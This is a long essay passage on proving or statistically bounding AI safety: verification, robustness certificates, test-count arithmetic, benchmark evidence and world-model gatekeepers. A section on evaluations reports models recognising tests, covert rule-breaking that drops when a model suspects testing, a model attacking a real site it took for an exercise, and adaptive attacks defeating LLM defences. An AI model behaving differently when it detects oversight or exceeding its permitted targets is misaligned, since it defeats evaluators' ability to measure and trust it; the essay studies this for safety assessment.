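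This makes the certificate statistical. With δ = 0.001, the chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound on p too high is at most 1 in 1,000. If the bound is correct, none of the nearby inputs fail. Somebody who certifies 10,000 images this way could expect up to 10 false bounds.

Cohen and his co-authors certified a large image classifier as correct and robust on 49 percent of test images, for changes to the image within a distance of 0.5. Each image has 150,528 numbers, and changing every one by a third of a brightness level reaches that limit. The certificate applies only to the majority vote over many runs of the network, and doesn't cover a single run of the original network.

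*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for bounding the probability of rare unsafe outputs, rather than proving that they never occur.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Most robustness proofs cover only inputs near a chosen one. To prove something about a network's behaviour across all its inputs, some researchers first try to reverse-engineer its weights into an algorithm that people can understand, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

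Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a one-layer transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and reports the largest. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and these averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could also run a model on every one and compare the accuracy they had proved with the true accuracy.

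They found that the models put more weight on larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers barely matters, so one proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about the order. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, but guarantee less:

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proved, on average |
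|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the model weighs numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The longest of these proofs tests every possible input, which is impossible for a useful language model. The middle one takes about 4 million times less compute and gives up less than 5 percentage points of accuracy.

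The shortest proof loses so much because it must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. A trained network contains many small effects that look like noise. They may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason, so it must allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. These allowances build up over the calculation. With a cruder treatment of the unexplained effects, the short proof guaranteed only 35 percent, and some other short proofs guaranteed practically nothing.

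Even the good bounds cover only average accuracy over equally likely inputs, so they don't show which inputs the model might fail on.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. This is valuable, but much more modest than certifying that a model is safe. There is little sign so far that such proofs have been extended to large language models, and worst-case allowances would probably build up much more in a network with dozens of layers.

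### Estimates that can be overturned

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research nonprofit, is trying to avoid those allowances by giving up proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), its founder Paul Christiano and his colleagues proposed heuristic arguments, which produce an estimate by treating two quantities as unrelated, then revise it if someone points out a connection.

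For example, suppose each input to the two-input network is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and someone wants to estimate the average output without running the network. The average of h₁ is 2. If the inputs are independent, x₁ + x₂ − 2 has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. Treating it as normally distributed gives an average of about 0.163 for h₂ and therefore about 1.837 for the output, compared with the correct figure of 1.833.

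Suppose somebody then points out that the two inputs are always equal. The standard deviation rises to about 0.58, and the estimate falls to 1.770, while the correct figure is 1.75. Both estimates are good, but the argument didn't limit how wrong either could be, and the original estimate would have stood if nobody had noticed that the inputs were equal.

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which extends this approach to much larger networks. Their method calculates the averages and variances of the numbers in each layer, along with more detailed measures of how those numbers vary together. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than random sampling using the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

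The method's advantage also grew for rarer events, which ordinary sampling estimates poorly. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually train networks against estimates of how likely such events are, greatly reducing the risk of rare catastrophes.

However, these networks had random weights, and their inputs were random noise. The paper's theorems bound the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for any single network could still be badly wrong. Training makes a network's weights depend on each other and on the data, and an argument based on independence will leave out those connections unless someone finds them. In the paper's only training experiments, a simple network learns to imitate another network that has random weights. By 2026, the approach had produced a better way to estimate averages in untrained networks, but it had not given developers grounds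 to rely on its estimates for a trained language model.

### From a small change to a harmless answer

Better methods and faster computers may let verifiers handle much larger networks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes formal verification as feasible only for small networks so far, but predicts that people will be able to verify some individual properties of models with billions of parameters. They would still need to specify those properties.

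Local robustness is popular partly because its definition is exact and fits on one line, but this also makes it narrow. Alur and colleagues note that tests of image classifiers often limit how much each pixel can change, whereas in practice the changes come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Thin fog, for example, greatly changes almost every pixel but hardly affects what a driver should do.

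Distance works even less well for text. Deleting "not" from "do not mix bleach with ammonia" turns a warning into dangerous advice, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that researchers don't yet have an adequate mathematical model of which changes to a text preserve its meaning.

One set of VNN-COMP problems gets around this by using examples. Its small networks classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Software turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The designers generated many rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. Verifiers then had to prove or refute the claim that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 claims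 and refuting 662.

These results about boxes are exact, but it is less clear what they establish about sentences. A user may find a rewording that the designers didn't generate and that falls outside the box. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a person could type.

Recognising a question is much easier to specify than answering it harmlessly. There is no agreed formal statement of "the answer is harmless", even for a single question. A developer could train a network to act as the judge that Melo and colleagues describe, then try to prove that the model never gives an answer the judge would reject. A verifier might one day prove that, but the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the judge accepts.

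## What tests and statistics can guarantee

Nobody can yet prove that the coding agent rarely deletes files its owner needs, because its neural network is far too large for a verifier. Its developers can instead run the agent on many tasks and count the deletions. If those tasks come from the same source as the ones the agent will face in use, the developers can use statistics to derive a guarantee about the failure rate from the count.

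### The rule of three

Suppose the agent deletes a needed file in a fraction p of all tasks, and testers draw n tasks independently from the same source. Each task has a 1 − p chance of going well, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers usually rule out any p that would give a clean run a chance of less than 5 percent. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05

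Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in an article titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

With a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives the about 3,000 clean tasks that the deletion claim needs. An agent that passes this test doesn't necessarily have a 95 percent chance of meeting the claim, since that also depends on how many bad agents people test. If a developer tests ten versions that each delete a needed file in 1 task in 1,000, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets a clean run. A developer who reports only that version is misusing the rule.

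Good agents can also easily fail the test. An agent that deletes a needed file in 1 task in 2,000, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a deletion. Testers who want to allow for one deletion must plan about 4,700 tasks from the start. If they repair the agent after a deletion, they have a new agent and must start counting again.

### A billion hours without a catastrophe

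The rule of three becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses aviation's requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Supporting that at 95 percent confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each carrying passengers for 3,000 hours a year, would still need a century.

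The requirement's strictness is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system that barely meets it has about a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met a standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear, which is coincidentally close to the figure from the rule of three.

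Debugging slows down because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Three teams can also write the program separately, with the system using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority output is wrong once in a million runs, over 300,000 times as often. Knight and Leveson had found that separately written versions share mistakes. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence at this level without measuring how often versions fail together, which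 takes as long as testing the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone with no prior knowledge of a system, after watching it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and the projects are similar enough to compare, then by similar reasoning the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of success.

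Regulators have approved such software anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority couldn't fully verify the Airbus A320's software, which it had certified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although its drafters accept that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

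Self-driving cars have a less extreme version of the problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If deaths occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before people start using the cars.

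### Adding prior evidence

These calculations use only the test results, but engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In 2011 Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues proposed a cautious way to use that knowledge, now called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify that much detail. In the conservative version, engineers state only one or two beliefs and assume the worst about everything else.

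Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90 percent confident that a program has no faults and so never fails. They want to claim that it fails in at most 1 run in 1,000. The worst case for them is that, if the program does have faults, its failure rate is only just above the limit, because a higher rate would be easier to notice in testing. After n clean runs, their confidence in the claim is at least

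> 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

Confidence reaches 95 percent after about 750 runs, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. With the same belief, after any period without a failure, the engineers can be at least 97 percent confident that the program will run for that long again without failing, compared with Littlewood and Strigini's even odds.

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to Kalra and Paddock's problem in 2020. It can greatly reduce the test driving needed, but engineers have to justify their prior belief. For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, engineers who start at 90 percent confidence still need about 85,000 years of failure-free operation to reach 95 percent, while those who start at 95 percent need no testing. At such extreme levels, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior belief, as Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993.

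A proof could justify 90 percent confidence that the routine guarding the agent's folder has no faults, but nobody could justify the same confidence in an agent that has already deleted files. Its developer might instead be 90 percent confident that the agent deletes a needed file in fewer than 1 task in 10,000. Supporting the deletion claim would then take about 830 tasks without such a deletion. But the developer's initial confidence would probably be based on earlier versions of the agent, which may have behaved differently.

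### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds a margin to each prediction. This guarantees that the true value falls within the resulting limit with a chosen probability, regardless of how accurate the prediction method is.

Suppose a program estimates how many files the agent will change in each task, and the owner wants an upper limit that holds 90 percent of the time. She takes 99 finished tasks, subtracts the estimate from the true number in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 12, her limit for a new task is the program's estimate plus 12.

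In general, with n finished tasks and a permitted miss rate of α, she uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

> P(true value within the limit) ≥ 1 − α

This follows from ranking the new task's error by size together with the other 99. If the new task could equally well have come anywhere in the sequence, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 12.

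The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 tasks is equally probable. This assumption is weaker than independence. For example, cards drawn from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each draw changes which cards remain. But tasks that get harder over time are not exchangeable, because the hardest is most likely to come last.

The 90 percent is also an average over the possible sets of finished tasks. Even if the tasks are independent, there is about a 6 percent chance that the owner's 99 tasks produce a limit that holds less than 85 percent of the time. With 999 finished tasks, that chance is close to zero.

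Averaging over new tasks causes a more serious problem. Suppose that in a tenth of tasks the user edits files alongside the agent, and the program always badly underestimates the changes. The limit could hold in all the other tasks and in none of these:

> 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%

The guarantee is true, but it is no use to someone who always works alongside the agent.

If the owner knows about this group, she can calculate a separate limit from finished tasks of that kind, but she can't do this for every individual case. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can give useful limits with 90 percent coverage for every possible input without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, the same one almost never occurs twice, so she can't infer anything certain about it from past data, and only an infinitely wide range would guarantee the coverage.

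In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues studied a compromise: guaranteeing 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, without naming the groups. A crude way to do this is to aim for 99 percent coverage overall, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most a tenth of it. The researchers proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

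### What a clean benchmark is worth

AI developers often test for harmful answers with a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. The method compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is some fraction r of p. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

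> [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

Kaur mainly uses r = 0.5, so the harm rate under the better hypothesis is half the rate p under the worse one. AdvBench, a popular benchmark, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 in 1,000, a run with no harmful responses multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by 0.77, which lowers a 50 percent belief in it to about 43 percent. If p is 1 in 100, the same result lowers that 50 percent to about 7 percent.

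Kaur concludes that benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms but not very rare ones. If developers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model produces a harm that occurs on fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

This arithmetic is correct, and some of the advice would be easy to follow. For example, a developer could report an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the harm rate instead of reporting that the model gave no harmful answers on AdvBench. Comparing two models takes more data. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and none of the eight suites contains that many. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's explanation that calling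 a model safer than its predecessor means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts and p at 1 percent, it is 1.4 times as strong. But about five harmful answers are then expected under the worse hypothesis and between two and three under the better one, so a single harmful answer also supports the better hypothesis. This reversal, which Kaur acknowledges, makes the comparison much less striking. A clean result outweighs a harmful answer that counts against the model only when p is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

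The better hypothesis still allows a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 200. A model with that failure rate would have only a 7 percent chance of a clean run on AdvBench. A clean run is therefore a reason to suspect that both hypotheses are too pessimistic, a possibility the comparison leaves out.

The formula needs several inputs that people have to judge, although Kaur says that the boundary between what a benchmark can and cannot establish "is not a matter of judgment". A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is acceptable, needs about 9,200 clean prompts when p is 1 in 1,000. With starting odds of 10 to 1 that it is acceptable, the number falls to about 4,600. With even odds but an acceptable rate only 10% below p, it rises to about 46,000. The formula is valuable because it makes these choices explicit,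 so other people can dispute them.

The limit of 100,000 tests is also a choice. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases, about 1 in 47,000, in which models had reached real systems. If each run had that chance independently, a set of 3,000 runs would have had a 94 percent chance of missing the problem. But the real runs differed in their tasks and environments, so the count doesn't establish a rate for any particular use.

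Kaur's analysis is more encouraging about testing with skilled attackers. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would when p is 1 in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each in response to the model's last answer, has also run only one trial.

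### When the next case is not like the tests

All these methods rely on an assumption about how the test cases relate to later cases. AI systems can break that assumption in several ways.

Alur and colleagues describe statistical methods as brittle when conditions of use change. Benchmarks may also be unrepresentative from the start. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows that the two benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but it is weak evidence about attacks, which ordinary users rarely attempt.

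When tests come from the wrong source, adding more of them won't help, but a bound on how much they differ from actual use will. If no kind of task is more than five times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the tests. After 3,000 test tasks without a failure, the owner could claim a failure rate in use of at most 5 in 1,000. She would need evidence for the factor of five, and no factor covers a kind of task that the tests left out.

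Attackers create a different problem because they choose the inputs. If one prompt in a million makes the agent delete everything, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 defences for language models. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, examines when an attack success rate counts as a measurement of a system's safety. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of attackers choosing the inputs when the changes to an input are small, because the defender supplies the randomness.

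Agents also affect their own later inputs. Testers may give the agent a fresh copy of the folder for each task, but in use, each task starts with the folder as the last task left it. If the agent mislabels a backup on Monday, it might delete the wrong file on Tuesday. Conversations can deteriorate in a similar way. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper that criticises single-prompt tests and warns that a model may handle the first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth.

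Testers can deal with this by counting whole conversations or whole periods of work as single trials, but this leaves far fewer trials. If 3,000 clean tasks came from 150 weeks of 20 tasks each, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/150, or one bad week in 50. The loss is smaller when the tasks within a week are only weakly related. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 tasks count as about 1,030 independent ones. The correction is approximate, and testers have to estimate ρ.

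Models that can recognise a test are harder to assess. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This matters because there is evidence that models sometimes behave differently in tests than in use. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments found that this awareness reduced covert rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

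If a model deletes files only when it finds no sign of a test, a million tests without a deletion place no limit on how often it will delete files in use. A model can also cause harm by mistaking a real system for part of a test. SC Media describes a test in which a model was told it had no internet access when it did. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise.

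A better way to test such a model is to sample from real use. The owner could let the agent finish a month's work, then pick 3,000 of its tasks at random and check them for deletions. The agent couldn't behave differently in the checked tasks, because they were chosen only after the work was done. If the checks are reliable and none of the 3,000 tasks involved a deletion, the owner can conclude with 95 percent confidence that deletions occurred in at most about 1 in 1,000 of that month's tasks. However, any deletion she found would already have destroyed someone's real file, and applying the result to next month's tasks would again require an assumption.

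### Putting a number on the exceptions

The rule "the agent doesn't delete needed files" holds, in Aristotle's phrase, "for the most part." A statistical guarantee can replace it with an exact claim about how common the exceptions are. For example, it can state that the agent deletes needed files in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks from a stated source, according to a method that gives a false bound at most 5 percent of the time. If Aristotle's phrase is a statement of frequency, this bound supplies the missing number. But the phrase can also be read as describing a nature that something can hinder, and the bound doesn't identify what hinders it, just as a doctor can know that a remedy fails one patient in a thousand without knowing which patient or why.

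A number also makes it possible to reason from one such rule to another. In the earlier example from medicine, such reasoning failed because the two rates described different groups of patients. But if two kinds of mistake each occur in at most 1 in 1,000 of the same set of tasks, at most 2 in 1,000 of those tasks contain either mistake, however the two are related. If each bound comes from a test with 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10 percent.

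The agent's owner still has to decide whether her next task comes from the same source as the test tasks. If she wants the agent to reorganise the only copy of her thesis on a drive that three other people are editing, the tests may have included nothing similar. She could ask for a new test on similar tasks, but somebody would have to decide which tasks count as similar.

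## Carrying a guarantee from a model to the world

Tests give the agent's owner little information about a task unlike any of them. Some researchers therefore want to base guarantees on a mathematical description of the world, which can cover untested situations. The guarantee then depends on whether the description is true.

### Harm made physically impossible

Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious proposal, which is to write down what AI systems must never do and then build machines that can't do it. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he means "provable" in the sense that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, not in the weak sense of persuading a judge.

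The basic component is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run a program only after verifying its proof. Similar hardware would control dangerous equipment through "provable contracts", which let a drone or a laboratory machine act only if the action follows stated rules. Other contracts would control how people change those rules, for instance by a vote.

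Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the AI chips, the DNA machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety before doing anything, so the attack could fail at any stage.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro don't expect to prove much about large neural networks because they consider them too messy. Instead, they propose using networks to discover useful methods, then having AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs. In a toy example Tegmark describes, he and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers. Software then extracted the network's method as a Python program, and they proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The example shows that a method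 learned by a network can be turned into a program that is proved correct, but addition has an exact specification, and few of the things people want from AI do.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that proof is the only path to safety on Gödel's completeness theorem. Unlike his incompleteness theorems, it is about what people can prove: any statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason roughly as follows:

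1. If a safety property has no proof, it is false in some model of the axioms.
2. Computers have finitely many states, so there must be a way to violate the property.
3. A powerful and malicious AI may find that way, and will then use it.

If the axioms describe a closed machine completely, an exhaustive search of its states would produce either a violation or a proof. This isn't true of a machine in a world that the axioms describe only partly. Suppose the axioms describe a lock but leave open whether a strong magnet can move its bolt. Nobody can then prove that only the key opens the lock, but that doesn't mean a magnet would open it. The missing proof is a good reason to test the lock with a magnet, because an attacker might try one.

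### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, includes this proposal and some less demanding ones. An AI system proposes an output, such as a plan or a program, and a verifier checks whether its effects would meet the specification according to the world model. Only approved outputs take effect, so people often call this arrangement a gatekeeper.

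A gatekeeper removes the need to verify a huge neural network. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the weights of AI models are "completely intractable to reason about". Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, largely agrees. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that the approach doesn't seek guarantees about large AI models, because the proof is about the formal world model.

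Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully. These are some of the levels:

| | World model (0 to 5) | Specification (0 to 7) | Verifier (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 1: human judges' intuitions | 1: ad hoc tests |
| Middling | 3: causal models that experts have audited | 4: logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
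| Strong | 4: a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties | 9: a proof, or a sound bound on the probability of failure |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, someone can stop the search at any time and know how much it has left uncovered. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model, because a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes only what would happen in the simulator.

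### True without being precise

Dickson objects that any such guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover's Mars landing. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but the guarantee didn't cover the physical landing or even a short circuit in the computer. Smith and Fetzer had made the same general point about programs decades earlier.

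Ammann replies that a model can be true without being precise. For example, a model might predict only that the temperature will be less than 50 degrees, and that may be enough for the guarantee.

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a room full of batteries, and the specification is that the room stays below 50 °C. Engineers can't predict exactly how much heat the batteries will give off, so their world model uses a range. With the cooling off, the room warms by between 0 and 2 degrees a minute. The room is at 44 degrees, and the AI system proposes leaving the cooling off for two minutes to save power. Under the model, the temperature will then be between 44 and 48 degrees, so the verifier approves. If it turns out to be 45.3, the model was still correct, though imprecise.

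Computer scientists call a model a sound over-approximation when it allows everything that can really happen, along with some things that can't. The extra possibilities can make the verifier reject a safe plan but can't make it approve a dangerous one.

Widening the range of heating rates in the model makes it more likely to be true, but can make a guarantee impossible. Suppose an engineer points out that a faulty battery might heat the room by 10 degrees a minute, and the team widens the range to between 0 and 10 degrees. If full cooling removes only 3 degrees a minute, the model now allows the room to warm by 7 degrees a minute even at full cooling. From 44 degrees it could reach 51 within a minute, so the verifier can't approve any plan. The narrow range still gives the engineers a useful guarantee, but one that doesn't apply if a battery fails.

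Engineers could make the narrow range accurate by using smaller batteries with walls between them, but they can't redesign everything an AI system affects.

In a comment on Ammann's response, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and non-vacuous (able to certify something useful). That seems too sweeping for cases like the battery room, where engineers can measure how fast batteries heat up. He is more convincing about open-ended settings. Nobody knows a useful limit on how a stranger might react to a paragraph of text, and Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots. She expects it to suit electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how many important uses of AI involve such well-understood systems.

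### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because an outside expert can dispute a stated assumption such as "at most 2 degrees a minute" more easily than one that is only implicit in a network's training data. Developers can also use the same world model to check later AI systems, which spreads out the work of building it.

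But writing assumptions down helps only with those that somebody has thought of. The first model left out the faulty battery, and the proof did not reveal the omission. The engineer who raised it was doing the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends as an alternative, so threat modelling is also necessary for building a good world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI system could be dangerous with a model far too incomplete to support a guarantee. A burglar can break into a house knowing only about one unlocked window, which is much less than someone would need to know to guarantee that the house is secure.

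### Probabilities that nobody knows exactly

Suppose the battery room loses its cooling only if the main pump stops and the spare doesn't start. The main pump stops on 1 day in 100. The spare is new, and tests show only that it fails to start somewhere between 1 and 5 times in 100. An ordinary probabilistic model requires a single figure for the spare's failure rate. An engineer who picks 3 in 100 will conclude that the cooling fails on 3 days in 10,000, which looks more certain than the evidence allows.

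Imprecise probability keeps the whole range, so the answer is between 1 and 5 days in 10,000. The verifier uses the worst figure, 5 days in 10,000. But this calculation assumes that the spare is no less reliable on the days when the main pump stops. If a power cut could disable both pumps, and nobody knows how often that happens, the only safe upper limit is 1 day in 100.

Some events, such as a technician propping the door open, may have no probability worth using. The model can include both possibilities without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to approve the plan both with the door open and with it shut. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict in a model that people can also understand.

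The range for the spare pump is based on tests, so it depends on the usual assumptions about samples. The list of things a technician might do has weaker support, because the main evidence for its completeness is that people who know the room couldn't think of anything else. A longer list is more likely to be complete, but if it includes a technician who sabotages both pumps, the verifier may again reject every plan.

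### Where the system starts

Dickson also argues that a model needs detailed data about the world's initial state, which people usually can't get. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

According to Ammann, only precise predictions need complete starting data. If the thermometer in the battery room can be wrong by 1 degree, a reading of 44 means the room is between 43 and 45. After two minutes without cooling, it will be between 43 and 49, so the guarantee still holds.

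This works because an error of 1 degree at the start is still only 1 degree later. In a chaotic system, however, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every minute, an uncertainty of 0.01 degrees exceeds 10 degrees after ten minutes, and a thermometer ten times as accurate would delay that by just over three minutes. Ammann accepts this limit and says the approach is best for areas where chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

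Physicists might also revise the laws a model is based on. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could then lose its relevance. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate under the conditions in which today's AI systems operate, and that a specification can forbid moving a system outside those conditions. That is a good answer for a battery room, but it would be less reassuring for an AI system that could discover new physics. Ammann says the approach is not meant to handle such systems.

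### Monitors and fallback controllers

Dickson's claim that guarantees would last only a short time has some mathematical support. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that covers n steps, relative to a model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system meets its specification in the real world is then at least

> (1 − ε)^n

Suppose each step is a minute and ε is one in a million. The guarantee then provides 99.86 percent assurance over a day but only 59 percent over a year. Keeping it at 99 percent for a year would require ε to be about 1 in 52 million. By the rule of three, engineers would need to watch the room for about 300 years without the model being wrong to support that value of ε at 95 percent confidence.

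One solution is to give the guarantee an expiry date, after which the system has to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Ammann also describes a design called black-box simplex, in which a simple fallback controller can take over from the AI system. The verifier then needs to check only that the fallback controller could still recover from whatever the AI system does next.

In the battery room, the fallback controller might turn the cooling to full power. If this takes a minute to have any effect, the room can warm by another 2 degrees first, so the fallback controller has to take over before the room reaches 48 degrees. A small program could therefore check the temperature every minute. Below 46 degrees, it lets the AI system set the cooling to any level for the next minute, because the room can't reach 48 in that time. At 46 or above, it hands control to the fallback controller.

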